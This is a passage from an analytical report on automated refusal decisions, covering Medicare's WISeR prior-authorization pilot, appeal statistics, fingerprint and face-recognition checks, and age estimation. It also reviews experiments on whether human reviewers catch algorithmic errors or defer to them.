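Approval rates differ widely between states. The Washington contractor, Virtix, approved 47 per cent of the requests it decided up to 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*, whereas Innovaccer said in August that it was approving about 80 per cent. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a law firm's summary of EFF's complaint, gives an approval rate of 62 per cent, and one of 84 per cent after human review. If both figures count the same requests, human review reversed more than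 half of the first refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of all requests in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026). None of these figures shows how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it suspected waste, so even a perfect reviewer would probably refuse a larger share of them than Medicare Advantage insurers refuse of all requests.

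The evidence of delay is better. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the expected 3. CMS had learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and CMS also questioned Virtix about its "denial patterns". The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog, while the Arizona company said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

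Innovaccer had warned CMS before the launch that its software was not ready, and planned to approve every request until it was. Automatic approval could protect patients only once the approvals were sent, and in EFF's records, Ohio doctors complained in March about waits of several weeks. One was still waiting after a month and a half for the tracking numbers that doctors put on their claims.

CMS has a serious case for checking some of these treatments. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF figures showing that average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent on WISeR treatments that year. Unnecessary procedures can also cause pain, bleeding or infection. WISeR excludes emergencies, and doctors who get approval for at least 90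 per cent of their requests can become exempt.

The argument is much stronger for skin substitutes than for the rest. High prices drove a lot of the spending on them, and Medicare can lower a price without examining anyone's treatment. The argument is weaker for Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer described in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). He had been getting a spinal injection every quarter for several years. This year he made one trip, learned that he needed approval, and had to make another for the injection, which meant 10 hours on the road.

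WISeR reduces the number of treatments. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other WISeR treatments by 19.5 per cent. The researchers don't know whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, and finding out would require following the patients who went without them.

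Clinicians must approve the refusals, which lets CMS say that no machine refuses anyone, but these clinicians work for companies that earn money from refusals. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* also reports the criticism that busy clinicians will defer to the software. Experiments discussed later have measured this tendency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 keeps the programme running.

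### What the rules demand of the reviewer

Medicare Advantage plans have faced tighter rules since 2024. They must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, and a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds. In guidance from February 2024, CMS said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not stop paying because of the prediction alone, and must consider the patient's current condition. A plan that disciplined its reviewers for departing from the predicted date would have trouble showing that it had considered the patient's condition.

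A 2024 federal regulation requires most insurers in government programmes to publish their approval and refusal rates each year. KFF notes that these rates combine all treatments except prescription drugs. They can't show whether a plan refuses too much rehabilitation or whether software was involved in the refusals.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated insurers. Their software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that judgement, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients. Under this law, an insurer would struggle to defend batch refusals like those in PxDx, or a cut-off date based only on other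 patients' records. But the law doesn't require insurers to publish override rates, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether reviewers assess each case or just sign the refusals.

Other states have followed. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a commentary on WISeR, also lists Washington among the states that forbid refusals by AI alone.

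These state laws leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and the health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. State insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare either, so patients in Arizona, Texas and Washington have to rely on CMS's own requirements for WISeR.

### Why few appeals and many reversals can go together

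Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that only about 12 per cent of these refusals led to an appeal, and that more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. At 80 per cent, that is about 307,000 reversals from 384,000 appeals, or slightly under 10 per cent of all refusals. The success rate on appeal does not show how many of all the refusals were wrong, because nobody looked again at the other 2.8 million. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to about 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

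The figures in the UnitedHealth suit are even less informative. If 0.2 per cent of refused patients appeal and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed, 100,000 refusals lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 succeed. Among the other 99,800 refusals, the share that were wrong could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

Some people don't appeal because they are too ill, don't know they can, or would rather pay a $300 bill. Sometimes the doctor chooses another treatment instead. Those who do appeal tend to have a good case and a doctor willing to do the paperwork. Some win, as in Tennessee, by sending documents that were missing the first time. A high overturn rate could therefore mean that most refusals are wrong, or that mainly people with strong cases appeal.

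Here are two invented insurers, assuming that appeals always produce the right result:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 980 | 980 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 220 | 220 |
| Share of refusals appealed | 12% | 12% |
| Overturn rate | 82% | 82% |
| **Share of all refusals that were wrong** | **20%** | **80%** |

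Both insurers would publish the same appeal figures, although B is wrong four times as often. At A about half of the wrongly refused patients appeal, compared with about one in eight at B. An outsider can't tell the two apart without examining refusals that nobody appealed.

A 2018 report on Medicare Advantage by the federal health department's inspector general found that 75 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). In 2022 the same office published a review of a random sample of refusals from one week in 2019, which found that 13 per cent of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The difference in years is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

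An error rate of 13 per cent is still far above the 2 per cent that the earlier calculation allowed for refusals without a review. If the same share applied to the 3.2 million refusals of 2023, insurers wrongly refused about 416,000 requests that year. The sample contained only 250 refused requests, so even a fairly small programme could run such a study. CMS already audits the WISeR companies' decisions. If it audited a random sample of refusals and published the results, doctors in Washington could see whether the treatments Virtix rejected were mostly wasteful or mostly necessary.

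## Can identity, age and face checks refuse people fairly?

An insurer can hold a refusal for a day while a doctor reads the file. Airport gates, ration shops and social networks check people in seconds, sometimes millions of them a week, and no one could afford to have a person judge every check before it takes effect. This makes them the hardest case for the view that a person must be involved in every refusal. But human reviewers only have to keep up with the people who fail a check, usually a small share of those who take it.

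### What each check compares

In one-to-one matching, a person says who she is, for example by showing a card, and software compares her fingerprint or face with the one on file under that name. Watchlist matching compares every face that passes a camera with all the faces on a list, usually of people the operator wants to keep out. Age estimation software estimates a person's age from their face without identifying them.

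| Check | What leads to a refusal | Wrong refusal | Wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | No match | The software fails to recognise the real cardholder | The software accepts someone else who is using her card |
| Watchlist matching | A match | The software mistakes a visitor for someone on the list | The software misses someone on the list |
| Age estimation | An estimate below the limit | The software takes a 17-year-old for 15 | The software takes a 15-year-old for 17 |

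The operator chooses how similar two images must be to count as a match. A strict setting makes a store less likely to mistake an innocent shopper for someone on a watchlist, but at a ration shop it turns away more people who are entitled to food. Reducing both errors at once requires better images or better software.

For watchlists, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) measures false alerts as a share of the searches for people who are not on the list. This share rises with the length of the list. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a visitor compared with 100 faces has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alert, and with 10,000 faces the chance is about 1 in 100.

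### Worn fingerprints and food rations

A second try helps people whose fingerprint check failed by chance, but it does little for people whose fingerprints are worn. Suppose an agency makes 1 million checks a week, all on genuine people, and the software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them, or 20,000. If every failure were bad luck, such as a badly placed finger, a second try would reject 2 per cent of the 20,000, leaving 400. But if half of the 20,000 have fingerprints worn down by age or farm work, and fail nine times out of ten, then 9,000 of them will fail again, along with 200 of the others. Most of these 9,200 people will be refused again the next week. The average of 2 per cent hides the fact that a small group of people almost always fail.

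A failed match is also poor evidence of fraud. If 1,000 of the million people are impostors and the software catches 99 per cent of them, it rejects about 21,000 people, of whom fewer than 5 per cent are impostors. At the costs assumed in the earlier calculation, the agency should approve all 21,000 without a referral. In practice that would be too generous, because impostors would soon learn that failing the check makes no difference.

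India has tried such checks on a very large scale through Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to each person's fingerprints and irises. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring people to prove their identity with a fingerprint when they collected subsidised food at ration shops. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the effects in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. In an area with about 15 million beneficiaries, the state randomly chose which sub-districts would get the requirement first, so the researchers could compare them with similar places that carried on as before. They measured leakage, the gap between the food the government sends out and the food households receive.

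The fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage by itself, probably in part because a fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop but not that the dealer gave her the full ration. The requirement also made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received 10 per cent less.

Leakage fell in a later stage, when the state used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have and cut deliveries to match. A dealer who had already sold that grain elsewhere had less for his customers, so they bore part of the loss. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell over the reforms as a whole, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. The economist Jean Drèze and others objected in Ideas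 for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that summaries of the study implied there was experimental evidence that leakage fell. They are right that the randomised comparison found no reduction in leakage. The evidence for the later fall comes from its timing, which is weaker than experimental evidence but still useful.

Between 2016 and 2018 the state also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to "ghost beneficiaries". The same economists surveyed a sample of the cancelled cards and found that close to 88 per cent belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire. A fallback for failed fingerprint checks at the shop could not have helped these families, because the state had already taken them off the list.

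In 2018 the Indian Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in *Puttaswamy v Union of India*. It held the government to an assurance that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because a check had failed, and wanted people to have other ways to prove their identity. Justice Chandrachud, dissenting, thought no failure rate was acceptable when the benefit was food.

The majority's answer works only if the fallback is available in the shop, but the dealer who runs the shop is the person the fingerprint check is supposed to control. If he can override the check, he can record sales to people who never came. Without an override, a widow with worn fingers depends on an official who may be a long bus ride away. The state could let the dealer sell her rice that day after photographing her and her card, and then investigate dealers who report unusually many failures, though some fraud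 would get through.

### Faces at the shop door

Watchlists raise a different problem, because very few of the people who walk in are on the list. Suppose 1 million people visit a chain of shops and 100 of them are on its list. The software recognises 90 per cent of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. That gives 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. A guard who threw out everyone flagged would be wrong more often than right, even though the software correctly cleared 99.99 per cent of the people not on the list.

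If the guard compares the two pictures first and spots nine out of ten false alerts, about 10 innocent people are still treated as matches, along with the 90 who are on the list. He may spot fewer than that, because the software has picked out visitors who look like somebody on the list.

From February to September 2024, the New Zealand supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tested face recognition in 25 stores to identify people who had been violent, abusive or caught stealing there before. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports about 226 million face scans, with many people scanned more than once, 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches. Nobody could have reviewed all the scans, but each store had an alert only about once every three days, so two trained employees could easily check each alert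 before anyone approached a customer. They did not confirm 534 of the alerts, or 31 per cent.

RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff still approached nine people mistaken for someone on the list and asked two of them to leave. The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error. One woman who was wrongly thrown out of a Rotorua store took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that the technology was discriminatory.

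The nine mistakes can be expressed as one in 25 million scans or one in about 190 alerts. When only five mistakes were known, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* argued that they should be compared with the number of people staff approached. About half of the alerts led to an approach, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, so the relevant rate for a shopper being approached is roughly 1 mistake in 100 approaches.

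The true rate could be higher. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post by Sagen for a civil liberties group, quotes the inquiry's full report as finding up to 13 failures of the checking process. For another 104 alerts, the stores' notes did not show whether the match was right or, in many cases, whether staff had approached the person. If all 117 were wrongful approaches, the rate would be about 13 in 100. That is almost certainly far too high, since many of the matches were probably correct and staff may never have approached some of these people, but the stores' notes are too poor to establish the actual rate.

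However, the evaluators estimated that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16 per cent, or about 115 fewer incidents such as assaults. Foodstuffs paid for the evaluation. Sagen also points out that the stores without face recognition stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely more on changes over time. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be very small for nine mistaken approaches to clearly outweigh it. The Commissioner found the trial lawful, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) warns that the software was developed abroad without enough training data from New Zealand, so nobody can rule out a bias against Māori and Pacific people. It says human checks must stay for this reason.

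The stores still use the system. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) raises the similarity needed for an alert from 90 to 93 per cent and keeps the rule that staff do nothing unless two of them confirm the match. At midnight the system deletes the picture behind an alert, but the company keeps a record without the picture for three years. This protects shoppers' privacy but hurts someone who complains the next day. Nobody can look at the picture that set off the alert, so she has to hope that the separate security cameras recorded her.

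The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had employees at the door when it used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of failing to protect customers from false alerts. Rite Aid told staff to approach most people on its watchlist, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The FTC says a single picture produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff told some wrongly flagged customers to leave without their prescription medicines. According to the complaint, false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones.

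Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy and often used blurry pictures. It also told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", which produced a list of tens of thousands of people. A list that long would by itself multiply the false alerts, as the calculation about list length shows. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The settlement bans it from using face recognition for security for five years. If it later uses any automated biometric surveillance, it must write to the people it acts against, investigate complaints, and shut the system down if it has reason to believe inaccuracies are putting customers at risk.

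Both companies had employees handle matches, but Foodstuffs asked two employees to question each match before acting on it, while Rite Aid told one employee to act. The extra checking added little work at Foodstuffs because it had kept its lists short enough for alerts to be rare.

Neither company's matching errors include people who were recognised correctly but should never have been on the watchlist. Whoever adds a person's picture to the list decides then to refuse him, perhaps months before the camera sees him. Foodstuffs requires two employees to confirm that the person behaved harmfully, keeps children and people with a disability off its lists, and does not share lists between stores. A man wrongly blamed for a theft needs a way to challenge his entry, because a more accurate camera would only refuse him more reliably.

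### Too young, or only young-looking

Age estimation makes most of its mistakes on people close to the age limit. Suppose the limit is 16 and the estimates have a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds fall within two years of the true age. If the software admits everyone who appears to be at least 16, it admits 31 per cent of people who are exactly 15 and refuses 31 per cent of those who are exactly 17. A platform can admit fewer children under 16 by requiring an apparent age of 18. It then admits only 7 per cent of the 15-year-olds but refuses 69 per cent of the 17-year-olds. Both thresholds admit almost everyone aged 25. The people who most need another way to prove their age are therefore 16 or 17, and many of them have neither a driving licence nor a credit card.

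Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms restricted access to 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that December, according to the online safety regulator eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). They had restricted more than 300,000 further accounts by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. These figures do not show how many people aged 16 or over lost an account by mistake. If such people held 1 per cent of the first 4.7 million accounts, the platforms would have wrongly restricted 47,000.

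The regulator has worried more about the opposite mistake of letting children through. eSafety found that three months after the law took effect, most under-16s who had previously had accounts had kept them or created new ones. Its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* criticises platforms for letting children repeat the same age check until they passed. If a 15-year-old has a 20 per cent chance of passing and each attempt is independent, she has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Allowing repeated attempts, which did little for people with worn fingerprints, makes this check far too easy to pass.

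Platforms also have a financial incentive to err towards refusing people. A platform risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't do enough to keep children out, but no comparable penalty if it wrongly shuts out a 17-year-old. Australian law gives her some protection, because a platform can't insist on a government identity document and must offer a reasonable alternative. eSafety's *Early days early insights* (2026) also calls for appeals that are fair, accessible and able to handle more demand. But she normally appeals after losing her account. A platform could greatly reduce the harm by keeping her messages and photos until she has had time to prove her age.

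Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, set no minimum age for social media. Since July 2025 it has required age checks on services that allow pornography and some other content that is harmful to children, so an adult who fails a check on a social network often loses access to certain posts but keeps the account. The Act requires services to have a complaints procedure for people who can't see something because the service got their age wrong. As in Australia, users get this remedy only after the refusal and only if they ask for it, but users in Britain usually lose less in the meantime.

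### When a fallback is good enough

There are four main ways to help someone who fails a check, and they suit different people.

| Remedy | Whom it helps most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A staffed desk | Someone with an unusual problem, such as another person's photo in her file | The desk is closed, or its staff may not let her in |
| Another form of proof | Someone with worn fingerprints who has a card or a phone | She has no documents and shares a phone |
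| Provisional access | Someone who needs food or medicine today | Nobody checks afterwards, and impostors notice |
| Rapid correction | Someone who will face the same check next week | It comes too late for the first refusal |

A help desk needs fewer staff than the number of checks suggests. If each of the 20,000 people who fail in a week needs three minutes of an employee's time, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about 27 full-time jobs. Giving three minutes to all 1 million people checked would take more than 1,300 full-time jobs. The failures may be spread over thousands of shops, so the agency would mostly need to give existing staff permission to help, and hire only a few more.

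The backup form of proof has to work differently from the first, because a second fingerprint reader mostly fails the same people. A code sent to a phone doesn't depend on fingerprints, but someone who borrows a neighbour's phone can't always receive it. Each alternative misses somebody, so a ration shop needs several in order: another finger, then a card or a code, then provisional access with a record of what happened. Someone should then correct the file of anyone whose fingerprints fail, or exempt them from fingerprint checks, so that they don't have to repeat the process every month.

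A fallback like this can replace a prior human decision when the only doubt is about proof. Nobody disputes that the widow is entitled to rice, and the check only failed to confirm that she is the person on the card. If an employee with the power to serve her looks at the card before she leaves, the software has made a referral rather than an automatic refusal. But if that employee goes home at five and the fingerprint reader stays on until eight, the shop refuses people automatically for those three hours. For food and medicine, the safest default during that time is to serve the customer and check later, with a limit on how often one person can be served this way.

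Letting people prove their identity at a desk afterwards does not work for watchlists, because an alert leads to an accusation. If a guard has already led a shopper out in front of her neighbours, proving that she is somebody else does little to help her. A person therefore has to confirm the match before anyone approaches the shopper. Based on the New Zealand figures, this seems practical for a shop with a short watchlist and few alerts.

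When an age check refuses someone, offering another automated way to prove their age is usually enough, since a 17-year-old who shows a passport an hour later has lost very little. But a 17-year-old who has no passport and looks 14 will fail every automated check, so a person should review the case before the platform permanently deletes anything.

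## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

People who argue for human review of every proposed refusal assume that reviewers will notice when the machine is wrong. To find out how often they do, an office has to check the refusals they approved. But the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, limits how many mistakes they could have corrected. If a system recommends 1,000 refusals, 80 of them wrong, and reviewers change 1 per cent, they correct at most 10 mistakes, and at least 70 wrong refusals remain.

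A high override rate proves much less, because reviewers may be overturning correct decisions. The table below uses the costs from the earlier calculation: 100 for a wrong refusal, 20 for a wrong approval and 2 for each review. Reviewing all 1,000 cases therefore costs 2,000.

| Reviewers | Wrong refusals corrected (of 80) | Wrong approvals added (of 920) | Override rate | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
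| Change very few results, but only wrong ones | 10 | 0 | 1% | −1,000 |
| Change results at random | 24 | 276 | 30% | −5,120 |
| Catch half the mistakes | 40 | 46 | 8.6% | 1,080 |
| Catch nine mistakes in ten | 72 | 92 | 16.4% | 3,360 |

Leaving aside the cost of review, reviewers do more good than harm only if they are more than 2.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. Their value therefore depends mainly on whether they can tell the two apart.

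### Following bad advice

Automation bias affects skilled professionals too. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All of them could see the mammograms, but that was not enough to prevent the bias.

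Newer work with language models points the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who got advice without the errors. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice, and all had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The study was small and used invented patients, but it suggests that a day of training may not be enough for offices that want their reviewers to catch a machine's mistakes.

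Explaining the algorithm to reviewers may not help much either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article written while the EU was negotiating the Act, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Caseworkers have less chance to learn, because they seldom hear what happened to the people they refused.

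Not every experiment finds automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

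This result is only partly reassuring, because it compares how people respond to advice from a machine and from a colleague. Someone who follows bad predictions from both equally often shows no special trust in machines, but still makes the mistakes. The result does suggest that part of the problem predates software. A junior official who checks a senior colleague's draft refusals may also approve them too readily.

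### Following advice that fits

The study with 904 participants also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It is more worrying than general laziness because a reviewer who rejects some of the advice looks independent. Suppose a system wrongly recommends refusing 40 applicants from a minority and 40 from the majority. If reviewers correct 10 of the recommendations in the first group and 30 in the second, they halve the number of wrong refusals but leave three times as many in the minority as in the majority.

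The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk scoring had discriminated against people without Dutch nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the bias can be reduced, although the scandal's effect may wear off.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a larger test that asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some got recommendations from a "generic" AI that discriminated and others from an AI programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in about 55 per cent of cases and were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

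These professionals departed from the AI's advice almost half the time, but no more often when it was unfair. They tended to accept suggestions that matched their own preferences, especially for candidates similar to themselves. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but left nationality bias in place. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

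One reason may be that discrimination is nearly invisible in a single file. A loan officer who reads a reasonable-looking refusal of a foreign applicant can't tell that the system would have approved a German with the same income. She would need to compare hundreds of cases, which is an auditor's job. The study therefore doesn't show that she would miss a wrong salary.

A more recent experiment on recruitment found that people copied a machine's bias very closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people choose between candidates for 16 occupations, using CVs matched for quality. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no group, they chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Because the candidates were about equally good, following the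 advice did not seem to mean choosing a worse one. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This is a useful effect for such a small step, but much too small to offset a biased system.

### When a score changes what people care about

A system that shows only a score, with no recommendation, can also lead to more refusals than its accuracy justifies. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a score changes only people's estimate of the risk or also how much weight they give that risk. They recruited 2,140 Americans online. About half considered whether to jail defendants before trial. The others considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which were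 meant to help people on low incomes, so the risk of default was not supposed to decide the outcome by itself.

Some participants saw a risk score with each profile and others didn't. Within each group, three quarters made decisions and the rest only estimated the risk. Green and Chen kept these tasks apart because people asked to estimate risk would think about it more when making decisions. They could then compare how often people refused applicants who seemed equally risky to others shown the same information.

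The loan scores made people's estimates of the risk of default more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. People should then have refused fewer applicants, but the refusal rate stayed about the same, at 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it, because the score also made them more cautious. When they put an applicant's risk at 30 per cent, the chance that they would refuse was 8.7 per cent without the score and 18.8 per cent with it. In a simulation, Green and Chen estimated that refusals would have fallen to 14.9 per cent if the score had improved people's estimates without making them more cautious. The added caution made refusals 8.3 percentage points higher than that.

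In the bail setting, the scores slightly reduced the share of defendants whom participants would have jailed, from 44.5 to 42.1 per cent. The share fell more for white defendants, so the gap between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. Participants did not notice that they had changed how they made decisions. Those who saw a score even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

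The participants were not officials, and they made 30 decisions in about 19 minutes with nothing at stake for anyone. However, Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 real judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made those judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. Green and Chen also report that judges across the United States have disproportionately overridden recommendations to release defendants. An office that lets reviewers turn approvals into refusals is likely to see some of the same behavior.

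A benefits office needs to consider which scores it shows caseworkers. If the law entitles people with incomes below some limit to support, their predicted risk of fraud is irrelevant to the decision. But a caseworker who sees "high risk" beside a claimant's name may well ask for one more document or interpret an ambiguous payslip against the claimant.

### Why agreeing is easier

Disagreeing with the machine usually takes reviewers more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

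In many offices, disagreeing with the system takes far more work than a few seconds of extra typing in an online task. Dutch caseworkers who use Avola must write a justification when they deviate from its result, and in the planned Nevada system the agency would investigate every disagreement. These rules are understandable, since someone should be able to find out why an official disagreed with the system. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes 20 minutes, a caseworker with 80 files has time to disagree only a few times a day.

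Disagreeing with the system also carries more personal risk. If a caseworker approves a fraudulent claim against the system's advice, her name is on the file, but if she refuses someone who is entitled, probably nobody will ever know. Lenders and judges face the same imbalance, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* suggests it may make them too harsh.

A recommendation can shift this risk. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the risk predictions given to judges stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. Independently of the predictions, lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, perhaps because a recommendation protected them from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. This evidence is older and comes from courts, but the same mechanism should work in a benefits office, where a recommendation to refuse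 protects the caseworker who refuses. If an office only recommended approvals, its staff would be protected when they approved a claim but would have to justify a refusal on its merits.

In Poland, advisers overrode the category an algorithm gave a jobseeker in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group. The lowest category offered very little help, so wrongly putting someone in it was close to refusing them help. Nobody measured how many jobseekers were in the wrong category. If it was 8 per cent, then by the bound at the start of this section, the advisers left at least seven out of eight mistakes in place. They could have caught nearly all the mistakes only if the algorithm was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe of such a simple method. Some advisers may also have changed a jobseeker's answers instead of overriding the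 category, as Australian aged-care assessors have reason to do, and the override rate would not count those cases.

### What the reviewer can see

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefits with a model trained on earlier cases, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for a manual check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

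Officials saw only the risk score, which made mistakes much harder to find. If the screen had shown "high risk, partly because the parent is not Dutch", an official could have recognised that this was no evidence of fraud. Instead, the official had to assume something was wrong and look for it. Childcare paperwork is complicated, so officials could often find a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and the authority then demanded back the whole year's benefit. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

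The model was only one cause. The authority also interpreted the law so harshly that small errors led to ruinous debts, and officials had targeted some groups of parents without using an algorithm. A reviewer who saw the reasons for a score but had to apply the same policy would have helped only some of the families.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls about a child who may be in danger, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, a model has shown the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. For a while, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so many of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructed the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners did. Screeners often rejected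 the wrong scores and were less likely to follow them than correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, this was possible because the fault affected information about a family's earlier contact with child-welfare services, which the screeners could look up correctly themselves. They had also just spoken to the caller. Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions at the same hotline and found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 per cent.

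The Allegheny study has limits. The screeners still followed some faulty scores, and even a correct score is only a prediction, so disagreeing with a faulty one doesn't prove that a screener made the right decision about a child. The researchers also did not assign the faults at random. But the staff were making real decisions, so the study is more relevant to a benefits office than an online experiment in which the decisions affect no one.

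### Where a person adds something

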